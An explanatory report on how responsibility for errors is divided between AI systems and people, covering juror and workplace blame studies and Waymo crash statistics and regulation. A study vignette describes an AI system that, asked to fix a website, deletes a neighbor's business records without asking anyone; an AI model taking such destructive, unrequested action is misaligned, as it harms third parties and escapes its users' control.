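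People also blamed an AI less than a human colleague in an imagined workplace. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to imagine approving bank loans with either an AI or a human colleague. An audit then found that the pair had discriminated against applicants, but didn't show which member had caused it. Participants took 48 percent of the responsibility themselves when their partner was an AI and 41 percent when it was a human. They still assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to the AI.

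People judging somebody else went further. In a second experiment, 602 observers assigned the employee about 65 percent of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, compared with 51 to 54 percent when it was another employee. It made no significant difference whether the pair had falsified clients' financial information or only mixed up file numbers. Across all four experiments, working with an AI added 7 to 14 percentage points to the human's share. Observers thought the employee had more freedom to act than the AI, which accounts for a little under half of the effect in the second experiment. The researchers didn't preregister any of the four experiments.

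Observers may well be right that a loan officer bears more moral responsibility than a piece of software, but they knew nothing about what caused the error. If an auditor reasons the same way and writes that the employee was responsible, the next reader will probably mistake that for a finding about the cause.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how people divide fault when the law says an AI system can't be at fault. In their preregistered experiment, 199 US adults acted as jurors, each deciding two of four fictional lawsuits over a $100,000 loss. In one case, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deletes his neighbor's business records from the server they share. In another, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers, and the friend loses his book deal. Jurors first divided the fault by percentage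 among the victim, the user, the company that built and ran the system, and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI wasn't a legal person and couldn't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

Of the 190 jurors who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36 percent) blamed the AI in at least one. This counts any share of blame above zero, including one juror's 2 percent. In total, 97 verdicts, about a quarter, assigned the AI some fault.

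Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim or the user instead of the company. Their two estimates of how often this happened are 73 percent and 27 percent of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. Three jurors who gave identical first verdicts in the leaked-novel case show why the estimates differ so much.

| Share of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
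|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second verdict, juror A | 10% | 55% | 35% | not allowed |
| Second verdict, juror B | 12% | 47% | 41% | not allowed |
| Second verdict, juror C | 25% | 30% | 45% | not allowed |

The higher estimate assumes that the company should take on all of the AI's fault, much as an employer answers for an employee. Juror A gave all 15 of the AI's points to the company. Jurors B and C gave some of those points to the victim and the user, so their verdicts count as leakage, as did 71 of the 97 verdicts.

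The lower estimate assumes that the three remaining parties should absorb the AI's fault in proportion to the fault already assigned to them. American law commonly uses this method to reallocate the share of a party who can't pay. By that standard juror B did nothing unusual, because scaling 10, 40 and 35 up to a total of 100 gives about 12, 47 and 41. Only juror C counts as leakage, along with 26 of the 95 verdicts for which the calculation is possible. The lower and upper estimates use the same verdicts and differ because they make different assumptions about where the AI's blame belongs.

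Each view has a weakness. About a quarter of the verdicts that blamed the AI came from two lawsuits in which, according to the facts jurors received, the company had done nothing to cause the harm, so it's hard to call it leakage when a juror declines to blame the company in those cases. Under the proportional standard, it is normal for a victim's share of the fault to grow because the law can't punish a machine. The experiment also had no group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the movement in both estimates may just be people changing their minds.

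Where the law deducts a victim's share of fault from the damages, the shift can cost the victim money. In the leaked-novel case, the author could recover at most $90,000 if the author's share of fault stayed at 10 percent. Juror C's second verdict would cut that to $75,000, although nobody had learned anything new about what the author did. The researchers wrote all four lawsuits so that the victim could have prevented the harm, for example by backing up files. Less of the AI's fault would presumably shift to a blameless victim.

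The jurors' comments suggest that some saw the AI as an agent in its own right. One gave it 65 percent of the fault for deleting the business records without asking anyone, and wouldn't separately blame the company because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion." Another assigned the AI's share of the fault to its maker, reasoning that a machine can't be held accountable. The more independent a system seems, the easier it may be to blame the system itself, which could become a problem as companies hand more work to AI agents.

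### When the record says "human error"

People are more likely to miss or excuse a machine's error if the output looks plausible, if the harm is unfairness rather than injury, or if a person had a chance to step in. They seem to be harshest when they see the mistake happen, when it physically hurts someone, and when the machine was doing a job people usually do and nobody else can be blamed. A program that ranks job applicants for a busy recruiter fits the first description, and a driverless taxi that hits a pedestrian closely fits the second.

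How much attention a flaw gets therefore depends heavily on where the software runs, not only on how dangerous the flaw is. A company could reduce scrutiny of its system without improving it, just by having a person approve each decision. If that person rarely catches anything, the error rate stays almost the same, but people can now blame the reviewer. Human review can still be useful, and some reviewers are clearly better than others. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But having a reviewer is weak evidence of safety until someone measures how many errors the reviewer stops.

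Blame shifting also distorts the comparison between machine and human errors more than underreporting does, because a misattributed error is both missing from the machine's total and added to the human one. Suppose a hospital records 100 wrong drug doses in a year, of which 60 began with a wrong software suggestion that a nurse accepted and 40 were the nurses' own errors. If investigators attribute 48 of the software's errors to the nurses who accepted them, the record will show 12 software errors and 88 human ones instead of 60 and 40.

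A manager who believed that record would retrain the nurses and might sensibly rely on the software more. The fault would stay in the software and produce the same wrong dose for the next nurse, and for nurses at every other hospital using the same version. Retraining might help nurses catch the wrong dose more often, but nobody would look for the cause, because the record shows no fault in the software.

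The investigators may have been fair to the nurse, who perhaps should have checked the dose. A person can deserve blame even when a machine also malfunctioned, but a form with room for only one cause can't record both. If the hospital also keeps a record of what the software suggested in each case, someone can later notice that 60 of the wrong doses match a suggestion. NHTSA's Standing General Order makes a similar check possible for the crashes it covers, because a company has to report that its automation was engaged even if the driver was at fault.

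## Are driverless-car crashes counted more strictly than human ones?

Yes, and for minor crashes the difference is large. Companies have had to report almost every scratch involving a driverless car, while about half of ordinary crashes are never reported to the police. In the raw numbers, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, seems to crash nearly twice as often as human drivers. When researchers count only crashes that a person would probably have reported too, Waymo crashes about a third as often as human drivers.

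### Two sets of records

California began collecting crash reports from companies testing self-driving cars in 2014, on a form called OL 316. Under *Reporting Collisions*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, the companies had ten days to report any collision that damaged property or hurt someone, however minor the damage. NHTSA's Standing General Order applied much the same approach nationwide in 2021. One company filed a report because its car had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

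NHTSA relaxed the order on June 16, 2025, when it added the $1,000 damage threshold. The change mostly exempts cases where another driver lightly bumps a driverless car. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency had found after thousands of reports that minor "fender benders" were less likely to lead to useful findings. This is some evidence that the strict rule came from a lack of data rather than a dislike of machines.

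Even with a similar reporting threshold, a driverless car's crash is more likely to be counted than a human driver's. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US car insurers, gives two reasons in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). A company risks more than a private driver does if it fails to report a qualifying crash. A light knock can also cause more than $1,000 in damage to a driverless car because its sensors are expensive and exposed.

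Human drivers' crashes are usually counted from police reports. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 7.5 million (53 percent) of the 14.2 million US crashes in 2019 don't appear in those reports. About a third of injury crashes are missing, mainly the milder ones. Police records leave out 34 percent of people with minor injuries, 27 percent of those with moderate injuries and 6 percent of those with serious injuries, but include everyone with worse injuries. Police records therefore miss many more minor crashes than driverless-car records do, but the two hardly differ on deaths.

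NHTSA uses the order to detect defects early, not to settle which kind of driver is safer, and says it did not design the program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It doesn't ask companies how many miles they drive, so the data can't be used on its own to calculate crashes per mile. The agency now expects about 5,400 reportable crashes a year from automated driving systems, even under the relaxed rule, while IIHS found fewer than 1,000 separate incidents in the three and a half years to the end of 2024. But Waymo alone went from about 50 million driverless miles by then to a reported 271 million through June 2026, so the increase in crashes doesn't show that the cars got worse.

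### From 1,692 records to 64 crashes

In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the two records comparable. They started with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under the federal order between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were updates or duplicates. For example, General Motors and its driverless-taxi company, Cruise, both reported each Cruise crash. Removing the repeats left 977 incidents.

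The researchers then read the companies' written accounts and dropped 239 incidents. In some, the car was off public roads, in a garage or a hotel driveway. In others, a person was driving, or the event wasn't what most people would call a crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on the car. Two more accounts were too incomplete to judge, which left 736 incidents.

For each of these crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had carried no costly sensors and no company name on its side. If an airbag had opened, the answer was always yes. If someone complained of pain but left the scene, that injury probably wouldn't have led to a police report. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed any case where no two did. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. Counting every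 "maybe" as a "yes" gave 159 police-reportable crashes, or 22 percent.

The crashes the researchers judged not police-reportable were mostly slow ones. Only 14 percent of crashes were police-reportable when the automated car was standing still, compared with 43 percent when it was going between 11 and 44 miles per hour. They judged that the automated car was or may have been the main contributor in 77 of the 736 incidents, about one in ten. They had to rely on the companies' own accounts, so the true share could be higher.

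Of the 159 police-reportable crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and 64 of those happened with no human driver in the car. The final comparison uses just these 64, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail.

To measure human crashes, Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the urban areas around the same four cities over roughly the same period, leaving out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet operate. They found 901,525 crash involvements over 222 billion miles. An involvement is one vehicle in one crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice. This is the right unit for the comparison because Waymo's record also has an entry for each of its own vehicles in a crash. According to Waymo's site, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing driverless cars with the first number makes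 the human crash rate look over 40 percent lower than it is.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Waymo compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
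| **All four** | **50.0** | **64** | **1.28** | **4.06** | **68% lower** |

The Austin result means very little because it rests on two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been about half the human rate. Across all four cities, the 95 percent confidence interval for Waymo's rate is 60 to 75 percent below the human rate.

The mix of cities doesn't explain the overall result, even though Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, where the human crash rate is high. People driving the same mileage in each city at the local human rate would have had about 192 police-reported crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

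### What the filter does to the comparison

If the researchers had skipped the question about a reasonable person, they would have counted 372 Waymo incidents with no human driver, the number left after they removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes. Over 49.957 million miles, that is 7.45 incidents per million miles, 83 percent higher than the human rate.

| Which Waymo driverless incidents count | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people (4.06) |
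|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable: "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police-reportable: "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Every row covers the same cars, miles and human drivers, and only the definition of a crash changes. Depending on that definition, the car looks either nearly twice as dangerous as a human driver or three times as safe. A news story that divided the number of federal reports by Waymo's mileage and compared the result with police statistics would make the first mistake, and the error would probably be larger because the original file also contains the duplicates.

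The conclusion depends heavily on the researchers' subjective judgment about which incidents to count. They accepted 64 of the 372 incidents and rejected 308. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about 203 police-reported crashes, so for Waymo to match that rate, the researchers would have to have wrongly rejected 139 incidents, or 45 percent of the 308. That seems unlikely, because the rejected incidents were mostly bumps at walking pace.

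A smaller error is quite possible. Teoh and colleagues checked their answers against notes in the federal data about whether the police had been involved, for instance by investigating. Police involvement was noted for 68 percent of the "yes" crashes, 42 percent of the "maybe" crashes and 16 percent of the "no" crashes. They think this suggests that they kept too many crashes, if anything. But the "no" group is much bigger than the others, so the police were involved in about 180 crashes across all three groups, which is more than the 159 they kept.

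Police can be involved in a crash without filing a report, and officers may come to a minor collision because there is no driver to exchange details with. But if all of these crashes belonged in the comparison, and the 16 percent also held for Waymo's 308 rejected incidents, Waymo's total would rise from 64 to about 113. Its crash rate would then be 44 percent below the human rate instead of 68 percent.

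### Correcting for underreporting only once

Researchers can reasonably account for unreported human crashes either by limiting the machine's record to crashes that people would have reported, as IIHS did, or by adding the unreported crashes to the human record. Doing both corrects for the same gap twice.

Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 55.4 percent of crashes, counted by vehicle, go unreported. Adjusting for this raises the human rate from 4.06 to about 9.1 per million miles. That rate should be compared with Waymo's unfiltered rate of 7.45, which is 18 percent lower. Comparing it with the filtered rate of 1.28 would make Waymo look 86 percent safer, but would include unreported crashes for people while excluding similar crashes for Waymo.

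The mistake is easy to make because the two facts usually appear together. Someone reads that Waymo has 68 percent fewer crashes and that people fail to report half of theirs, and concludes that the real advantage must be even bigger. In a 2017 study of Google's self-driving cars, Teoh and Kidd had asked only whether each crash met the legal threshold for a police report, which did not account for underreporting. They changed the question to cover what people actually report as well as what the law requires. The change may not account for all underreporting, since some real drivers hit a parked car and leave, which a reasonable person presumably wouldn't do. The human rate could therefore still be a little too low, but nowhere near by half.

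The two legitimate comparisons give very different answers, 18 percent and 68 percent, partly because even the raised human figure leaves out contacts too slight for anyone to mention in a survey or an insurance claim. Waymo estimates that in 41 percent of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. If the same share of the 372 incidents were that slight, and the human figure included no such contacts, excluding them would lower Waymo's rate to about 4.4, roughly half the raised human rate. The human estimate is also national, and cities differ. The filtered comparison is probably more reliable because it depends less on guessing how many crashes went unrecorded.

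The 22 percent share comes from reports filed before June 2025 and shouldn't be applied to later ones, because the new threshold already removes many of the minor bumps. Reducing the later count by 22 percent would correct for those bumps twice.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

The written accounts are weak evidence. Companies had blacked out at least part of nearly all of them, and some entirely. The accounts that could still be read often used phrases such as "minor damage," which could mean a scratch or a crumpled door. The mileage also comes from Waymo, so the study applies an independent method to company data.

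The result also provides no evidence about other companies. Cruise had 41 police-reportable crashes in driverless operation before it took its cars off the road in 2023. Thirty-five percent of its incidents were police-reportable, compared with 18 percent of Waymo's. Cruise may have been more dangerous, or it may only have driven in different places, and nobody can calculate its crash rate without its mileage. The California DMV's 2026 rules now require mileage data, which should eventually help.

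Geography could bias the comparison in either direction. Waymo drove mainly within the city of San Francisco, but the figures for human drivers also cover Oakland and the surrounding suburbs. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes are less severe on slow streets but more frequent on dense city streets. Arizona's damage threshold is lower than California's, so police records in Phoenix include smaller crashes, which may make Waymo look better there.

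Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent below the human rate, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, and an empty car can't have an injured occupant. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81 percent only damaged property, compared with 55 percent when the car had passengers. Having no one inside to injure is a benefit of a sort, but it isn't evidence that riding in a Waymo is safer. Empty cars don't explain the 68 percent figure, which includes crashes that hurt nobody.

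The human benchmark also includes people who were drunk, distracted or driving aggressively. That is appropriate for asking what happens when Waymo's cars replace typical driving, but less useful for asking whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person. There is no good record of how many miles such people drive. As a rough guide, national figures from Blincoe and colleagues show that alcohol caused about 8 percent of nonfatal crash injuries in 2019, and crashes with at least one distracted driver accounted for about 29 percent. Even if you removed both groups' injuries and none of their miles, the human injury rate would fall by less than 40 percent, leaving it well above Waymo's. Professional taxi drivers might be a tougher comparison, but Waymo says no public data exist for that benchmark.

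### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that, over 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo has a commercial interest in these results, but it publishes the underlying files, so outsiders can repeat its calculations.

The 82 percent is very close to the 81 percent that IIHS found for injury crashes, but the two arrive there differently.

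| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's cars | People |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, through 2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 |
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo counts every crash in which someone reported an injury, whether or not a person would have called the police. It raises the human rate on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. IIHS instead removes the Waymo crashes it judges a person would not have reported to the police, and does not adjust the human rate. Each method corrects for underreporting once. Combining the lower Waymo rate from IIHS with the higher human rate from Waymo would correct for it twice and produce a 93 percent reduction in the injury crash rate, which neither study supports.

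In San Francisco, the comparison depends heavily on which human drivers are used. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate there at 6.71 per million miles, and IIHS puts it at 1.27. The underreporting correction explains only a small part of the difference. Most of the rest presumably arises because Waymo's figure is based on drivers on the busy streets its cars use, while the IIHS figure is based on drivers across the whole Bay Area. Waymo's cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's method and 76 percent fewer by the IIHS method. Waymo's method fits its routes better but involves more modeling, so the exact percentage for any one city is less reliable than the general direction.

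Crashes in which an airbag opened are a useful check because counting them takes much less judgment, and Waymo's airbags will fire even if the car is empty. Waymo reports 0.29 crashes per million miles in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, against 1.61 for human drivers, again 82 percent lower. Waymo did not correct these figures for underreporting, so the true gap is wider if people fail to report some of these crashes. This comparison is probably the best single answer to the objections about subjective coding and empty cars.

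Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. The IIHS study found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers in those areas would have had only about one, on average, over the same distance. Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to report a separate result for deaths.

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smallest in rear-end crashes. It reports 48 percent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, compared with 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections. IIHS found that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars, but with only 13 such crashes, the true difference could be zero. A car can't do much about an inattentive driver behind it, though it can make a rear-end crash more likely by braking unexpectedly.

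The 2025 change makes that fault harder to detect. If a driverless car stops abruptly for no good reason and the car behind taps it, causing less than $1,000 of damage, the company no longer has to report the crash to NHTSA. NHTSA acknowledges that an automated car can contribute to a crash while standing still. It relies on customer complaints, news coverage and reports of the more serious cases to reveal the problem.

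## How do the public and regulators react when a driverless car crashes?

Officials often open an investigation within days of a driverless car crash, even when the company has a low crash rate. Their decisions can affect every car that runs the same software, whereas a similar crash caused by a person rarely has consequences for other drivers. The public also judges the machine more strictly than a human driver, and may hold its maker liable even when another driver caused the crash. There are good reasons for some of this strictness, but they mostly justify investigating machines more closely rather than blaming them more.

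### A death in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. Uber stopped its self-driving road tests everywhere, and eight days later Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Uber didn't resume self-driving tests on public roads until December, and then only in Pittsburgh.

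The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, spent 20 months on the case. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software's classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, but it never identified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Even so, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

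Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. They charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had been badly inattentive, so some of the blame was fair. But the nearest human received the entire criminal penalty, the pattern Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes.

More than 6,000 pedestrians died on US roads that year. Local police investigate most of these deaths, and prosecutors decide whether to charge the driver. The NTSB investigates very few of them, and no governor orders other drivers off the road because they might have the same fault.

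### A minor injury in Santa Monica

The second case began with a much less serious crash. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo was driving past an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of January 23, 2026. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a line of traffic and ran into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo was going 17 miles per hour when it began to respond. It braked but still hit her. She walked to the curb with minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) gives the impact speed as less than 6 miles per hour.

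Waymo told NHTSA about the crash the same day, and on January 28 it filed the report required by the Standing General Order. NHTSA opened an investigation that day. Its notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles, although only one had hit anyone. The agency wanted to know whether the car had been cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, how the software was meant to behave near schools, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB also started an investigation. It was the second recent federal probe of Waymo's behavior near children, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026).

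The investigators can examine the driving in far more detail than a police officer normally could. The car hit the girl in a 25-mile-per-hour zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone. At 17 miles per hour, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds, so whether the Waymo broke the limit depends on exactly when it sped up, which its records should show. For a human driver, investigators would probably have to rely on memory, unless a camera or the car's data recorder had recorded the speed change.

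Waymo said that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 miles per hour. If so, the car did better than that driver would have. But a very careful person might have been driving more slowly past a line of cars full of children, and that is the behavior NHTSA chose to investigate.

Opening the investigation didn't take any cars off the road, so in that respect Waymo's fleet fared much as a human driver would have. A California driver who injures a child has to file a report with the DMV and may get a ticket or a claim from the family's insurer, though many minor injuries never reach police records. The investigation itself is the large difference, because two federal agencies wouldn't normally examine a person's driving over an injury that needed no ambulance, let alone the driving of 3,066 others.

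### A freeway ban without a crash

The toughest official response to Waymo in 2026 followed incidents that, according to the company, caused no injuries or collisions. On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco, another appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11, the California DMV barred the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered areas where construction crews were working.

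Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The company kept operating on ordinary streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. The California ban lasts until Waymo can show that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company also filed a federal recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times.

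A person who drove into a closed lane would probably get a ticket if an officer saw it, and nothing otherwise. The DMV acted six days after the Burlingame incident, slightly faster than Arizona acted after a death. That response looks proportionate given the history. Waymos had driven into construction zones in May, and the company had paused freeway rides. It had also recalled nearly 4,000 cars, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, and gradually resumed service from late July. By November the DMV was responding to a supposed fix that hadn't worked, and a person who kept driving through roadworks after repeated warnings might also lose their license.

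It's still unclear whether Waymo was worse than human drivers at avoiding closed lanes. People also drive into roadworks, and there is no matching human rate to compare with the 11 entries. The DMV could reasonably decide that the risk to a construction crew was too high either way.

Frequent investigations of driverless cars don't always lead to severe punishment. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating 22 reports of Waymos behaving unexpectedly or possibly breaking traffic laws, including 17 collisions. It closed the case fourteen months later without further action, citing two recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

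### Blaming the car that was hit

Experiments suggest that the public would judge human and automated drivers differently even if officials treated them alike. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), Franklin and colleagues report two studies in which people blamed both kinds of driver less when a mistake was hard to avoid, but blamed automated drivers more overall.

In three experiments with more than 5,000 participants, De Freitas and colleagues (*Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, 2025) described crashes in which one vehicle was not at fault, and varied whether that vehicle was automated or driven by a human. Participants held the company behind the blameless automated car more liable for the damage than they held either the human driver or the company that made that driver's car.

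The researchers' explanation is that an automated car stands out in the story, so people think more about what it could have done differently, such as braking earlier or swerving. Once they can imagine it avoiding the crash, they are more inclined to make its manufacturer pay. They are less likely to think about what a human driver who was hit could have done differently.

News stories similarly draw attention to the driverless car. In July 2026, a woman was critically injured in Los Angeles. Waymo says that another car struck her as she crossed the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. ABC7 San Francisco's headline was *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). A month later in Denver, a driver rear-ended a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. Police cited the driver for following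 too closely. Metzger (2026) cleared the Waymo in the headline, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, but such an ordinary crash probably wouldn't have made the news if a Waymo hadn't been involved.

Two headlines can't show how common this is. But if the effect is real outside the laboratory, making cars that drive better won't protect companies from liability for crashes that other people cause. As driverless cars spread, they will be involved in more such crashes even if they never make a mistake.

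### How much safer do people want the cars to be?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, tried to estimate how much safer a self-driving car must be than a human-driven one for the public to find it equally acceptable. They surveyed 499 people about scenarios with different levels of traffic risk, some involving self-driving cars and others involving human drivers. For each kind of car, they fitted a curve relating the share of people who found a risk acceptable to the logarithm of that risk. They then compared the risk levels at which the same share of people accepted each kind of car.

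Respondents considered self-driving cars tolerable only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For broad acceptance, half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one. The table compares these thresholds with Waymo's crash figures, converted to the same form.

| Standard or result | Reduction in risk | Times as safe as people |
|---|---|---|
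| Liu and colleagues, tolerable | 75% to 80% | 4 to 5 |
| Liu and colleagues, broadly acceptable | 99% | 100 |
| IIHS, police-reportable crashes | 68% | 3.1 |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 82% | 5.6 |
| Waymo, crashes with serious injury or death | 95% | 20 |

Waymo would pass the lower standard on injuries, narrowly fail it on all police-reportable crashes, and fail the higher standard on every measure. This comparison is rough, because each crash figure covers a different kind of harm and few people have a reliable sense of what a hundredfold reduction means. The higher standard may also be impossible to meet on roads shared with human drivers, because even a perfect car would still get hit from behind.

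Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that driverless cars have to be "magnitudes safer" if companies are going to expand. He also thinks people shouldn't expect the technology to work perfectly, and that companies would earn more trust by being open about its limits, including how often remote staff help the cars.

Public opinion can shift quickly after a crash. In polls by AAA, the US motoring organization, the share of US drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car fell from 78 percent in early 2017 to 63 percent at the end of that year, then rose to 73 percent in April 2018, a few weeks after the Tempe crash. Among millennials, it rose from 49 to 64 percent between the last two polls. A driver using driver assistance in a Tesla had also died in March 2018, so the polls can't isolate the effect of Herzberg's death.

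Fear of driverless cars lasted well beyond the news coverage. AAA still found 71 percent of drivers afraid in 2019 and 61 percent in early 2025, when only 13 percent said they would trust a driverless car. Yet by then people were already taking hundreds of thousands of Waymo rides a week. Most of the drivers AAA surveyed had presumably never been in one, and their answers may not predict whether they would take a ride if offered one.

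### Reasons to treat a fleet more strictly

The best argument for treating driverless cars more strictly is that every copy of the software can have the same fault. Suppose a mistake happens once in 10 million miles. A person who drives 13,000 miles a year would make it about once every 770 years, so investigating that person's habits would be of little use. Waymo's fleet averaged about 12 million miles a month between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, so it would make the same mistake roughly every 25 days. One crash can therefore be good evidence that the fleet will have another.

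When all the cars in a driverless fleet share a fault, each crash investigation is more valuable because investigators have something specific to find and remove. A shared fault doesn't mean that the fleet is more dangerous per mile than human drivers. Ten thousand people driving the same distance might make more mistakes in total, but they would make different ones for different reasons.

Deterrence is a weaker argument, because fines and prison can make people drive more carefully but have no such effect on software. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) explains that criminal law usually requires a guilty mind as well as a wrongful act. It isn't obvious what a guilty mind would mean for a car. Countries have handled this problem differently. In the UK, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay when an automated vehicle injures someone while driving itself.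 India's law assumes that every car has a human driver, who would probably be held responsible unless they could prove otherwise.

But penalties can deter a company even if they can't deter its software. Waymo stands to lose money when a state closes freeways to its cars, which gives it a reason to fix the cars. So the argument supports penalizing the company instead of the machine or the nearest human, but not penalizing it more heavily than a person.

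Inspection is also easier when the car has recorded everything. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs how a Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop, but three cars passed the bus anyway. The Waymo sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth car passed. The worker answered "No," so the Waymo drove on, and the car behind followed it.

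Six vehicles, including a Waymo, passed the bus. Investigators know precisely why the Waymo did. The five others broke the same law, but nobody knows if their drivers were distracted, impatient or just following the car in front. The bus had cameras that could identify them, so they may well have received fines, but only the Waymo became part of a federal investigation.

The asymmetry is striking, but it doesn't seem unfair. Questioning the other five drivers might have improved five people's driving, while finding out why a remote worker gave the wrong answer, and why the software relied on it, could improve thousands of cars. The ease of inspecting a Waymo's mistakes is a reason to look harder at them, but not to think worse of the car, which had stopped when the others didn't.

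### When one fix doesn't fix the fleet

Supporters of close scrutiny often add that a company can correct a fault in all its cars at once, whereas human drivers have to learn separately. The school-bus case shows that this advantage depends on the fix working. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymos that had passed school buses. Waymo said it finished updating its software on November 17, and it issued a recall in December. But most of the incidents came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street, and schools in Atlanta recorded six.

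On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new case on 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) gives the Austin incident as an example. A software update might not have prevented that incident, because the car had stopped correctly and a person told it the wrong thing. Calling the problem a software defect could have led investigators to miss part of the cause, much as blaming a nurse could hide a fault in a hospital's software.

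The construction-zone recall in June didn't fix the problem either. A failed fix reverses the usual advantage of software, because the company may send every car back into the same situation believing the problem is solved. Checking after a recall is therefore at least as important as the first investigation. NHTSA took almost a year to open its formal review of the school-bus remedy, while the DMV took about six months from the first construction incidents to the ban.

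### The cost of waiting for perfection

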